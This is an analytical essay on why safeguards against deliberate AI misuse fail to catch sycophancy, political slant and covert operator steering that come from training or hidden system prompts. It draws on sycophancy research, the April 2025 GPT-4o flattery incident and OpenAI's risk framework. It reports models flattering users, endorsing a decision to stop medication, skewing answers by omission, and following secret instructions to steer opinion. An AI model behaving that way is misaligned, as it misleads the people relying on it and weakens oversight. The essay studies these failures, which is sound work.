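# Why safeguards against AI misuse do not reach flattery, slant and steering that come from training

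## Two sources of information harm, user intent and model dispositions

Companies that offer chatbots built on large language models expect some users to mean harm, and guard against them with usage policies, refusals, account bans and identity checks. Critics of these safeguards point out that a chatbot can also distort what people believe when the user means no harm. Its training, or instructions the user never sees, can lead it to flatter the user, favour one side of a political question or promote somebody's cause.

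A city is about to vote on a congestion charge. A campaigner against it asks a chatbot for forty social media posts in the voices of forty invented residents, each claiming that such charges have never reduced traffic anywhere, which the campaigner knows is false. Someone reads the posts and comes away convinced that the charge cannot work. An undecided voter tells the same chatbot she has heard that these schemes don't do much and asks if that is right. The chatbot praises her for asking, dwells on the schemes that disappointed and leaves out the ones that worked, so she also comes away convinced that the charge cannot work.

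A company has a fair chance of catching the campaigner, because the request mentions invented residents, the volume is unusual, and the account may have a history of misuse. The voter's message contains no sign of misuse.

### Terms

Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm, as the campaigner does. A misuse safeguard is a measure triggered by a harmful request, a suspicious account or an unverified identity. A disposition is a stable tendency in a model's outputs that comes from training or standing instructions, not from the user's request. Disposition-driven information harm occurs when a disposition damages people's beliefs or decisions during ordinary, permitted use, as happened to the voter.

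Several dispositions could have produced the answer she received. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Slant is systematically favouring one side of a contested question, in content, tone or willingness to help. Agenda-driven influence is steering users towards an undisclosed goal held by a developer, an operator (a business that builds its own product on the developer's model) or another third party. One way to tell sycophancy from slant is to change what the voter says she has heard. If she says she has heard that congestion charges work very well and the chatbot agrees with that too, the fault is sycophancy. If it criticises the charge whoever asks, the fault is slant. If it does so because a motorists' lobby operates the chatbot and secretly told it to, the slant is also agenda-driven influence.

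The word sycophancy presumes a human motive, as Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, but a model's outputs can fit the definition above without one. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues trace the word to ancient Athens, where it came to describe people who used false accusations for personal advantage. They also found that none of the measurement studies they reviewed had examined how people perceive sycophantic answers. Agreement is often correct, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only inappropriate agreement, which they define as endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

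### How a disposition arises

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model until it is good at predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous corpus. This objective does not measure truth or balance. If seven in ten passages about congestion charges in the corpus call them a tax on drivers, a model that predicts well will tend to use that wording too, even if nobody at the company chose it.

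Some deference to the user seems to come from the same source. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly on its own, added a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", where B was wrong, and measured how far the model's probabilities shifted towards B. The shift appeared in every base model tested, meaning a model fresh from pretraining, and it was larger when the sentence was credited to a professor than to a stranger who usually gets such things wrong. Much of the shift did not depend on trust in experts, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse any answer, produced at least half of the shift that the professor's statement did.

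Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on example requests paired with good responses. Preference optimisation follows, in which raters compare pairs of responses and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. The early account of sycophancy attributed much of it to this step. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected, labelling each pair of responses on 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters chose. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and the same raters also leaned towards truthful answers.

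The arithmetic of optimisation explains how so slight a preference can matter. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work through the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. A second model, the reward model, converts the raters' choices into scores. In the usual formula, the difference between two responses' scores is the logarithm of the odds with which raters prefer one to the other. Suppose raters choose between an answer that agrees with a mistaken user and one that corrects her, and they pick the agreeing answer 55 times in 100. The odds are 55/45, or 1.22, so the agreeing answer scores ln(1.22) = 0.20 higher. Optimisation then reweights the model's answers:

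new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β stands for how hard the developer optimises. Each one-unit increase in β multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by 1.22.

| Agreeing answers before optimisation | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 12% | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 7% | 36% |

At β = 10, a model that used to agree half of the time agrees nearly nine times in ten, although its raters still prefer agreement only 55 times in 100. If raters instead preferred correction by 55 to 45, the model in the top row would go from agreeing half of the time to 12% at β = 10. Moderate optimisation changes little where the model almost never agreed to begin with, as the bottom row shows. The values of β are only illustrative, and the calculation assumes all agreeing answers are equally good, which is not true in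 practice.

Real reward models favor agreement with the user on some questions and correction on others. Shapira and colleagues used reward models to score both kinds of answer to questions in which the user stated something false. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. Selecting high-scoring answers raised the rate of sycophancy on those questions and lowered it on the rest. OpenAI said that giving user feedback too much weight was part of the reason for the flattering GPT-4o update, which it withdrew in April 2025.

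Human raters also vary in how much they favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable response to the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators from five countries. It was often widest where agreement was appropriate, but on mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly disfavoured it. A 55:45 split, which is a 10-point gap, is therefore plausible for some datasets and too large for others, depending largely on whom the developer asks.

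A model can learn sycophancy from preference comparisons that contain no flattery. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined OLMo 3, an open model. To teach it quality, its developers had used a large model to write many of the preferred responses and a tiny one to write the rejected ones. But the large model was also 22.5 times as likely as the tiny one to drop a correct answer under pressure, and training on these pairs raised OLMo 3's rate of doing so from 12% to 32%. The researchers searched the data for examples of this behaviour and found none. When they swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's responses were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

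Developers also write rules for how a model should behave, and may have another model grade its responses against them. Even well-meant rules can encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues started with a long list of values seen in real conversations and picked 20, including supportiveness and empathy, that looked likely to make an automated grader favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a small model with rubrics that emphasised these values, and compared it with training under matched rubrics that suppressed them. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised the values. Randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others, so the study shows that rubrics can have this effect but gives little evidence of how often they do.

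The last source, the system prompt, requires no training. It is a set of standing instructions that a developer or operator gives the model and that users usually do not see. An operator can add a line telling the model to present congestion charges as a failed policy, and the next answer will reflect it. Two chatbots that run on the same model can therefore have opposite slants. Text placed before a question can affect the answer even when it contains no instruction to persuade. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, inserting a profile of the user before the query raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points.

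### What each training stage contributes

If sycophancy came only from ratings, it should first appear when preference optimisation begins. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested for it in 741 saved copies of 30 open model lineages, from early pretraining through to release. They gave each copy a short moral account, such as one whose narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, so that every copy started from the same answer. The user then disagreed, asked "Are you sure?" or made a neutral remark. They measured yielding as how much more often the verdict flipped after disagreement or "Are you sure?" than after the neutral remark.

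In most lineages, yielding to the user was already present before post-training. The stage at which it rose varied with the data. In OLMo 3 (7B), a contrary opinion from the user raised the flip rate by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage and by 59 points soon afterwards, once the developers had mixed instruction-style text into the corpus. In Apertus, a Swiss open model, the effect stayed low through pretraining and rose from 10 to 27 points at supervised fine-tuning. Later stages increased the effect in some lineages and reduced it in others, with a median change of 11 points between base model and release.

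Post-training determined which questions a model yields on. Huang and Cai compared two models built on the same base, Llama 3.1 8B. On the peanut account, a contrary opinion raised the chance of a flipped verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own version. A released model's weak points were much easier to predict from its own preference-optimised copy than from a sibling model or the shared base. The study used only 240 English items, each with two possible verdicts. It also cannot isolate which factor was responsible, because data, training time and model size all change together along a lineage.

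Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) go further in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, arguing that preference optimisation is a minor cause of sycophancy. In three open model families, the sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of the score after preference optimisation, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Fine-tuning also used between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference optimisation. On this reading, developers who choose the data are more responsible than users who like to hear that they are right. Yang and colleagues acknowledge, however, that larger commercial models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and that those models had themselves been through preference training.

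Separating two behaviours, as Yao and colleagues did, resolves part of the disagreement. Every base model deferred to claims made in the question. Abandoning an answer when the user objected afterwards was largely absent from the base models but appeared in every post-trained one. How much the preference stage contributes is still unsettled. Preference optimisation reduced capitulation in the Tülu 3 family, whereas in OLMo 2 capitulation grew at each stage. For OLMo 3, Blank and colleagues found that it more than doubled, while Yang and colleagues, using a different pushback test, measured a rise of 3.3 points. Sycophancy does not seem to originate in any single stage, and results for one training recipe are a poor guide to another. All of these are open models, mostly small ones, because the companies behind the leading chatbots do not release the model copies saved during training that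 such work needs. The evidence also covers only sycophancy and does not show that political slant develops in the same way.

### Capability and propensity

Capability is how well a model can do something when told to, and propensity is how often it does it without being told to. The campaigner uses the model's capability to write persuasive falsehoods, while the voter encounters its propensity to give flattering or lopsided answers to a fair question. A model can be high in one and low in the other. It might write persuasive propaganda on request and still answer every voter evenly, or it might be too weak to write a convincing post and still flatter everybody who uses it.

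Sharma and colleagues asked assistants to analyze famous poems but named the wrong poet. Each assistant could attribute the poems correctly when asked, yet the assistants frequently went along with the wrong name. Their ability to identify the author did not determine the answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, found something similar inside three open models. At the point where the model forms its answer, the user's stated opinion arrives some layers before the answer itself. In one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a small set of components carries that opinion. Switching those components off removed most of the sycophantic agreement and left accuracy on plain questions nearly intact.

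Capability and propensity also need different tests. To measure capability, an evaluator instructs the model to do something and sees how well it performs. To measure propensity, the evaluator asks the questions ordinary people ask, without that instruction, and counts how often the model does it anyway. Blocking the campaigner's request restricts access to a capability but does not change the answer the voter gets.

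There are three positions on this gap. Critics of current practice argue that misuse safeguards cannot reach information harm that comes from a model's dispositions, so this harm needs its own tests, training and rules. Others argue that deliberate misuse threatens the gravest harm and that limited safety effort should go to it first. A third group holds that misuse and dispositions cannot be separated, because a developer or operator can misuse a model by giving it a disposition.

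## What each misuse safeguard detects and what it lets through

One way to assess the critics' case is to follow a single harmless conversation past every safeguard a company operates. Suppose the undecided voter has never received a warning and showed her passport when the company asked for it. The congestion charge is now on the ballot, and she asks the chatbot which way to vote. It gives her four paragraphs on what the charge would cost drivers and shopkeepers and one sentence on traffic, then adds that many people in her position will vote no. Each statement is true. The slant comes from the model's training, and no operator asked for it.

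### Usage policies

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) all regulate what customers may do with a service. OpenAI's current version took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's has applied since 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, and Google's dates from December 2024. Anthropic's policy covers anyone who submits inputs, including people using the app, businesses that build on the model, and those businesses' own users.

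A user's action is therefore the trigger. Anthropic may respond by warning the user or by limiting, suspending or ending their access. According to its help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google sends notices and, after repeated violations, may restrict the person's use of its AI products or their Google account.

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbid producing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and creating fake comments or voter letters. The campaigner with the forty invented residents breaks both rules, but the voter doesn't break either because she is asking for herself. Google bans misleading claims about democratic processes when somebody makes them "in order to deceive", which doesn't cover the voter's conversation because nobody in it is trying to deceive anyone.

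Anthropic's rule on elections forbids using the product to generate misleading information in political contexts, including about policies, and does not mention motive. Read literally, it might cover the answer the voter received. But the rule applies to users, and she is the only user in the conversation, so enforcing it would mean warning the person who was misled.

A usage policy could catch the chatbot's answer only if it applied to the company's own model. Companies put their rules for models in separate documents. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, makes objectivity the default and prohibits hiding relevant viewpoints to nudge the user, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models contains a similar principle, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).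 Companies apply these rules by training and testing the model, so the staff who police accounts are not involved. The usage policy only gives the voter a way to complain. For example, Anthropic invites users who think an answer is biased to send an email or press the thumbs-down button. But this voter asked the chatbot because she knew little about congestion charges, so she is unlikely to notice what it left out.

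Usage policies cover slant that an operator introduces. If a motorists' lobby ran the chatbot and secretly told it to oppose the charge, the policies would apply to the lobby as the developer's customer. Anthropic forbids customers to conceal who sponsors messages meant to influence public opinion, and OpenAI forbids public-facing campaign chatbots. The developer could find the evidence by reading the lobby's system prompt.

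### Trained refusals

A refusal comes from the model itself. In post-training, developers reward it for declining certain requests, and it then tends to decline similar ones. A refusal is therefore a disposition too, but one triggered by a harmful request, which the model detects from the content of the request and the conversation so far. The model usually declines, but a company can choose a milder response. OpenAI, for example, now answers requests for images of election interference with cartoon-style pictures, to reduce the risk that viewers mistake them for photographs.

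Anthropic's election test for refusals consists of 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for help with campaign content. A model does well if it declines the harmful requests and complies with the legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. If legitimate requests are scored only on whether the model complies, the voter's lopsided answer would pass, because the chatbot was willing to help her.

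Anthropic measures slant with a different test, which uses prompts that express views from across the political spectrum. A model scores poorly if it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%, results that Anthropic could not have learned from a refusal score.

A developer could train the model to decline whenever someone asks how to vote. That would remove the closing remark about people in the voter's position, but leave the four paragraphs on costs and the one sentence on traffic. To catch that imbalance, the model would have to recognise the slant in its own draft, using judgement that came from the same training as the slant. It might manage this if a developer trained it to imagine the answer it would give a supporter of the charge, but training it to decline requests for bomb recipes doesn't teach it to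 make that comparison.

### Input and output classifiers

Classifiers are separate models that score text for signs of prohibited content. An input classifier scores the request, and an output classifier scores the answer. Anthropic describes real-time safeguards that may block or limit an output, and notes that a block doesn't necessarily mean the user broke a rule. It also uses classifiers to flag possible violations for enforcement. Google combines automated systems with human reviewers, who look for scams, invasions of privacy, attempts to bypass its safety protections and similar misuse.

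The voter's question contains nothing for an input classifier to flag, because thousands of people ask the same thing before any election. An output classifier has a better chance, since it reads the text that contains the slant, but it screens for material such as weapons instructions, which is dangerous whoever receives it. To catch the slant in the voter's answer, it would have to compare the answer with the evidence on congestion charges and detect what was missing. Checking for imbalance alone wouldn't be enough, because an accurate answer is also one-sided when nearly all the evidence points one way.

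Flattery can be easier to spot in a single answer. A classifier could flag lavish praise for a hopeless business plan if it could tell that the plan was hopeless. Judging the plan is harder than recognising a request for malware, and a classifier that did so would no longer be detecting misuse.

Companies also have a good reason not to set classifiers to catch everything questionable. Anthropic wants enforcement to focus on actual misuse and to leave alone "the millions of ordinary conversations happening every day". A system that interrupted every contestable answer about a ballot measure would obstruct many people who had done nothing wrong. So the system is working as its designers intended when it lets the voter's conversation through.

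### Account bans and threat investigations

Some misuse shows up only across many conversations. OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team works with its safety and security staff to look for covert influence operations, and the company has published reports on what it finds since February 2024. Anthropic's threat intelligence team does similar work. Before launching Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without a human prompting each step. With safeguards removed, those two models each completed more than half of the tasks.

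They detect patterns, such as a group of accounts posting for the same hidden sponsor, and the remedy is to restrict or close the accounts. The voter has one account and asked one question. If the company banned her, the next voter who asked would get the same answer.

There is a pattern in her case, but it runs across users, and account monitoring isn't designed to detect patterns of that kind. Suppose that an even-handed chatbot's answers about the charge lean against it 50% of the time, and a slanted chatbot's lean against it 65% of the time. If an investigator who considers the two equally likely reads one answer that leans against the charge, the probability that the chatbot is slanted rises to 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.50), or 57%, which is too low to act on. Now suppose she collects 200 answers given to 200 different people. A slanted chatbot would produce about 130 that lean against the charge.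 An even-handed one would produce about 100, give or take 7 or so, and would almost never reach 130 by chance. The figures are invented, but they show why nobody can establish a modest slant from a single conversation. The company has all 200 answers, but to find the slant it would have to sort them by topic instead of by account, and the finding would not lead to a ban.

### Know-your-customer checks

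Know-your-customer checks, whose name comes from banking, establish who is using a service. Claude users may have to show a government photo ID and take a live selfie, which the outside firm Persona collects. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the occasions for this include access to certain capabilities and routine integrity checks, and the purpose is to prevent abuse, enforce policy and meet legal obligations. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* explains that the company occasionally asks ordinary users for ID to confirm that they are eligible to use its services. OpenAI has also screened new sign-ups against international sanctions lists, as the trade publication Biometric Update reported.

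Companies apply the strictest checks to hacking skills. OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, for people who do security work, requires individuals to verify their identity, among other requirements. Biometric Update says the aim is to tell authorised work from anonymous or potentially abusive use. Google has limited its strongest security tools to customers it chooses. *Google is launching three new AI models* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that only governments and trusted partners could at first use Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model that finds and repairs software flaws. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* likewise gives governments, healthcare providers and other high-priority defenders early access to advanced models.

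The identity check confirmed that the voter is who she claims to be, but more documents from her would not change how balanced the answer is. To judge that, she would need to know which responses the supplier's raters preferred, what examples the supplier used in fine-tuning, and what system prompt was in force that day. Companies collect identity data from customers, but customers have no comparable procedure for getting this information about the model.

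### The argument as premises and conclusion

Put formally, the critics' argument is this:

1. A misuse safeguard acts only when it detects a sign of misuse in a request, in the answer to it, in an account's behaviour or in a user's identity.
2. When a disposition distorts an answer during ordinary, permitted use, none of these contains a sign of misuse.
3. A safeguard that does not act on a conversation does not prevent the harm done in it.
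4. Therefore misuse safeguards do not prevent disposition-driven information harm, however accurately they detect misuse.

The claim that misuse safeguards act only on signs of misuse is nearly true by definition. A company could build a classifier to detect slant, and critics would welcome it, but it would be a different kind of safeguard.

A safeguard generally has to act on a conversation to prevent the harm in it, but there is an exception. Chatbots learn from web text and search it, so misuse that puts false text on the web can slant their answers. If a safeguard stops the campaigner from publishing fabricated residents, the next chatbot has fewer false sources. Anthropic explicitly bans seeding the sources that AI systems draw on with material that misrepresents where it comes from. Stopping the campaigner may make the voter's answer slightly better months later, but it does nothing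 about slant that comes from sincere writing or from raters who like agreement.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that ordinary use contains no sign of misuse. The lobby with the secret system prompt is a counterexample, since its instruction is itself a sign of misuse. A flattering model can also produce content that a classifier would recognise, for instance by encouraging someone who is planning violence. The claim is strongest when the slant came from training and appears in answers to fair questions, where each answer is accurate and only the selection of facts is skewed. In that case the critics seem to be right. In Anthropic's simulated influence operations, Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time. Raising that to 100% would be a real gain, but it would not change the four-paragraph answer that the voter reads.

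The argument doesn't show that harm from tendencies models learn in training is common or serious, that companies should spend less on preventing misuse, or that they ignore these tendencies. OpenAI's election plans list combating misuse and monitoring political bias as separate tasks, which is roughly what a critic would recommend.

Policy discussion has been slower to separate misuse from misalignment. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that policymakers increasingly understand misuse but are less aware of misalignment. It defines misalignment as behaviour that diverges from what developers or users intended, and its examples are mostly models that deceive or sabotage in staged experiments. Misalignment is an imperfect label for the voter's problem, because a developer might be content with a slant that its users would object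 to.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The argument so far rests on an invented voter, but critics also have a real case. In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally released a sycophantic model and then published two accounts of what had happened.

ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, then ran on the GPT-4o model. OpenAI periodically updated the model by testing many small training changes separately and combining them into one release. The April update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and one of its changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also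 reports that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The reweighting formula that Shapira and colleagues use shows how diluting a signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than a candid one, while the thumbs data scores it 0.2 higher. If only the primary signal counts, optimisation at β = 10 reduces a model's flattery rate from 50% to 5%. If the thumbs data gets 40% of the weight, the rate falls only to 27%. At 70% of the weight, it rises to 62%. These numbers are also illustrative, but small changes in the weights can produce such a result without anyone intending it.

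OpenAI then put the update through its usual review. The offline evaluations, which are standard test questions on areas like maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with other users'. The A/B tests relied partly on the same thumbs ratings as the new reward signal, so a model trained on that signal would tend to do well in them.

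OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, which it informally calls a "vibe check". Some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but it had not told these testers to look for it. It also had no deployment test that measured sycophancy, and its release process did not yet include research on related problems such as mirroring and emotional reliance. OpenAI launched the model on the strength of its good numbers despite the testers' unease, and later described this as the wrong call.

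The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples, several of which appear in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). ChatGPT had praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick and endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. Another user reported that after an hour of conversation, ChatGPT insisted they were a messenger from God. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

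OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared that week and blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer account followed on 2 May. The software developer Simon Willison had found the first account thin but welcomed the second. In *2nd May 2025*, Willison (2025) compared it to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in an AI's personality.

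### Whether a misuse safeguard could have caught it

Misuse safeguards let through almost all flattery that comes from training. Someone who asks a model for its opinion of a bad business idea breaks no usage policy and makes no request that the model should refuse. Closing their account would punish them for being flattered, and checking their identity would reveal nothing about the model.

Misuse safeguards should still catch some of the worst replies. Georgetown Law also mentions an allegation that ChatGPT supported a user's plans for terrorism. A request for help with such plans is harmful, so a refusal or an output classifier should stop an encouraging reply, whatever made the model so agreeable. But each safeguard would have recorded only one dangerous conversation with one user, and would not have revealed that the same update was also causing the model to flatter everyone else.

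OpenAI's description of its safety tests is the critics' strongest evidence. The tests that could block a launch were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". The company also tested the model's own conduct in answers about suicide and health. Its work on hallucination and deception had served more to track progress than to stop a release. Nine days before the rollout began, OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it was removing persuasion from its framework for severe risks and assigning it partly to misuse investigations. OpenAI had rules about dispositions, and its Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy, but no test that could block a launch checked whether the model complied.

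User feedback and internal monitoring exposed the flattery within a weekend because it was blatant. Georgetown Law relayed a warning from AI experts that subtler sycophancy would be harder to detect. The answer the voter received is subtle, and she would probably have given it a thumbs-up.

OpenAI promised to formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, based on proxy measures or testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good. It would add sycophancy tests to the deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It had said little about this update because it expected the change to be minor. None of these measures requires information about the user, and all except the announcements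 are ways of examining the model before its general release.

Three months later, Georgetown Law pointed out that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to check them. Georgetown Law's August follow-up, *AI Sycophancy* (2025), listed questions that outsiders still could not answer about any company, including which sycophancy tests it runs before a release, who approves an update, and whether it has measured how flattery affects paid subscriptions.

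## The case for putting misuse first

People can accept that misuse safeguards miss slanted answers and still want companies to work on misuse first. Safety staff are scarce and time before a release is short, so on this view a company should use both to prevent irreversible harms that could kill thousands of people. OpenAI wrote a version of this view into its rules in April 2025.

### OpenAI's five criteria

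Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk has to meet five criteria before the company will track it. Tracking means measuring the relevant capability before release and preparing safeguards for the point at which a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI explained that it set a high bar for severity so that the worst risks would get attention "commensurate with their magnitude". A biological weapon, an influence operation and a slanted chatbot fare very differently:

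| Criterion | What it requires | Biological weapon | Influence operation | Slanted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Yes | Yes, but a long one | Yes, but a long one |
| Measurable | Capability tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Yes | In part | Hardly |
| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Yes | Rarely | Depends on the subject |
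| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Yes | In part | In part |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Severe harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can remedy | Yes | Usually not | No |

OpenAI tracks biological capabilities, so by its own rules they meet all five criteria. It wrote only that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without assessing them against each criterion, so the verdicts on persuasion are open to argument.

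In the biological case, a model helps someone with only basic training make a known pathogen, which that person could not have done in 2021. OpenAI can test for this with questions on each stage of the work, from ideation to release. It estimates that spreading the ability to create a new agent of the worst class could cause millions of deaths. A software update cannot stop such an agent once it is spreading.

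An influence operation meets OpenAI's criteria less easily. The campaigner's forty invented residents might tip a close vote, but the vote would have to lead to something like a war before the harm counted as severe. Researchers can measure how far a model shifts opinion in an experiment, but not whether anyone will read the posts. Propagandists ran fake accounts long before 2021, but one person can now do work that used to take a team, which may count as new under OpenAI's wording about scale and cost. Journalists can expose the operation later, and platforms can delete its accounts.

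A slanted chatbot does harm through small distortions that add up across many voters. OpenAI's capability tests are poorly suited to finding this slant, because they estimate the most a determined adversary could extract from a model whose refusals have been removed, whereas an undecided voter encounters what the model tends to do. Severity depends on the topic, since a slant about vaccines during an epidemic could kill people and a slant about congestion charges probably won't. Newspapers have long been slanted, but none has answered questions privately for hundreds of millions of people. The chatbot falls furthest short on the last criterion, because its harm is slow and the developer can retrain it.

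So the criteria give a good reason to put biological weapons ahead of slanted chatbots, but almost no reason to put propaganda ahead of slanted chatbots. OpenAI was consistent and moved all persuasion out of the framework.

Critics object most strongly to the last criterion. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, could find no other technical explanation for dropping persuasion, although OpenAI pointed to its definition of severe harm. The blogger agrees that if people can deal with a harm after it starts, that is a good reason to leave it out. But a harm that builds up gradually can never be instantaneous, so however large it becomes, it meets the criterion only if it is irremediable.

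Some arithmetic shows how much this can exclude. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million weekly users and its flattery leads each of them into decisions that cost an average of one dollar a week. Then:

total damage = users × weekly cost per user × weeks until someone corrects it

The damage in the first week is $500 million. After 400 weeks, a little under eight years, it totals $200 billion, which is within OpenAI's range for severe harm. The harm never became severe suddenly, and the company could have fixed the model at any time, so the risk meets neither half of the criterion. The figure of a dollar a week is invented, and nobody has measured the real one.

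Defenders can use the same formula. If the company corrects the model after one week, the damage stays at $500 million, far below the threshold. The dispute then depends on how quickly somebody notices and fixes the problem.

### Correcting a model after release

OpenAI undid the update that made GPT-4o flatter users within about two days of recognising the problem, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it has been released. This is why OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with dangerous biological capabilities, and why defenders of putting misuse first think it reasonable to prevent irreversible harms and repair the others as they appear.

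Critics reply that restoring the model doesn't undo the harm its users have already suffered. Someone who stopped taking medication because ChatGPT applauded the decision may already be ill, and a vote can't be changed once it is cast. In the dollar example, correcting the model prevents further losses but doesn't recover the money already lost.

thezvi goes further and argues that people might be unable to undo persuasion once it worked, because it would have persuaded them not to. OpenAI's earlier framework had defined a critical level of persuasion at which a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. People who talked to such a model might come away convinced that it was harmless. No published experiment shows a model anywhere near that level, so this is an argument about future systems. A weaker version applies now, because people who enjoy flattery are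 unlikely to ask a company to remove it.

### Whether anyone would notice

Outsiders can inspect a slanted chatbot more easily than a propaganda campaign. Anyone can open an account and ask the chatbot about congestion charges. Journalists look for embarrassing answers, and rival companies have a commercial reason to publicise them. Propagandists hide their preparations, and the developer may be the only party able to see them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company's investigators may see operators choosing targets and drafting material, whereas social media companies usually see an influence operation once its posts are circulating. That is a fair reason for a company to put its own staff on misuse and let outsiders do more of the work on slant.

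The argument's weakness is that users are poor at spotting the distortion that matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, checked the claims that AI and human persuaders made in thousands of conversations and compared the results with what listeners thought. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. If people don't notice false statements, they are even less likely to notice facts that a chatbot left out.

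Rivals are a better check, but only where their models differ. If several companies train on similar web text and hire raters with similar tastes, their chatbots may share a slant, and comparing them will not reveal it.

### The difficulty of testing persuasion

When OpenAI published the criteria, Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, interviewed an anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI for *Fortune*. He thought it reasonable to handle disinformation and other malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He said persuasion is difficult to evaluate before deployment and more amorphous and ambivalent than the risk that a model helps with a chemical attack or a hack. The same article mentions research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories, so a high score on a persuasion test isn't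 bad in itself.

Persuasion is also harder to test. A developer can ask a model how to troubleshoot a laboratory process and check the answer, but a persuasion test needs people whose minds might change. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues took seven months and involved 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was releasing improved models more often and needed tests that could keep up.

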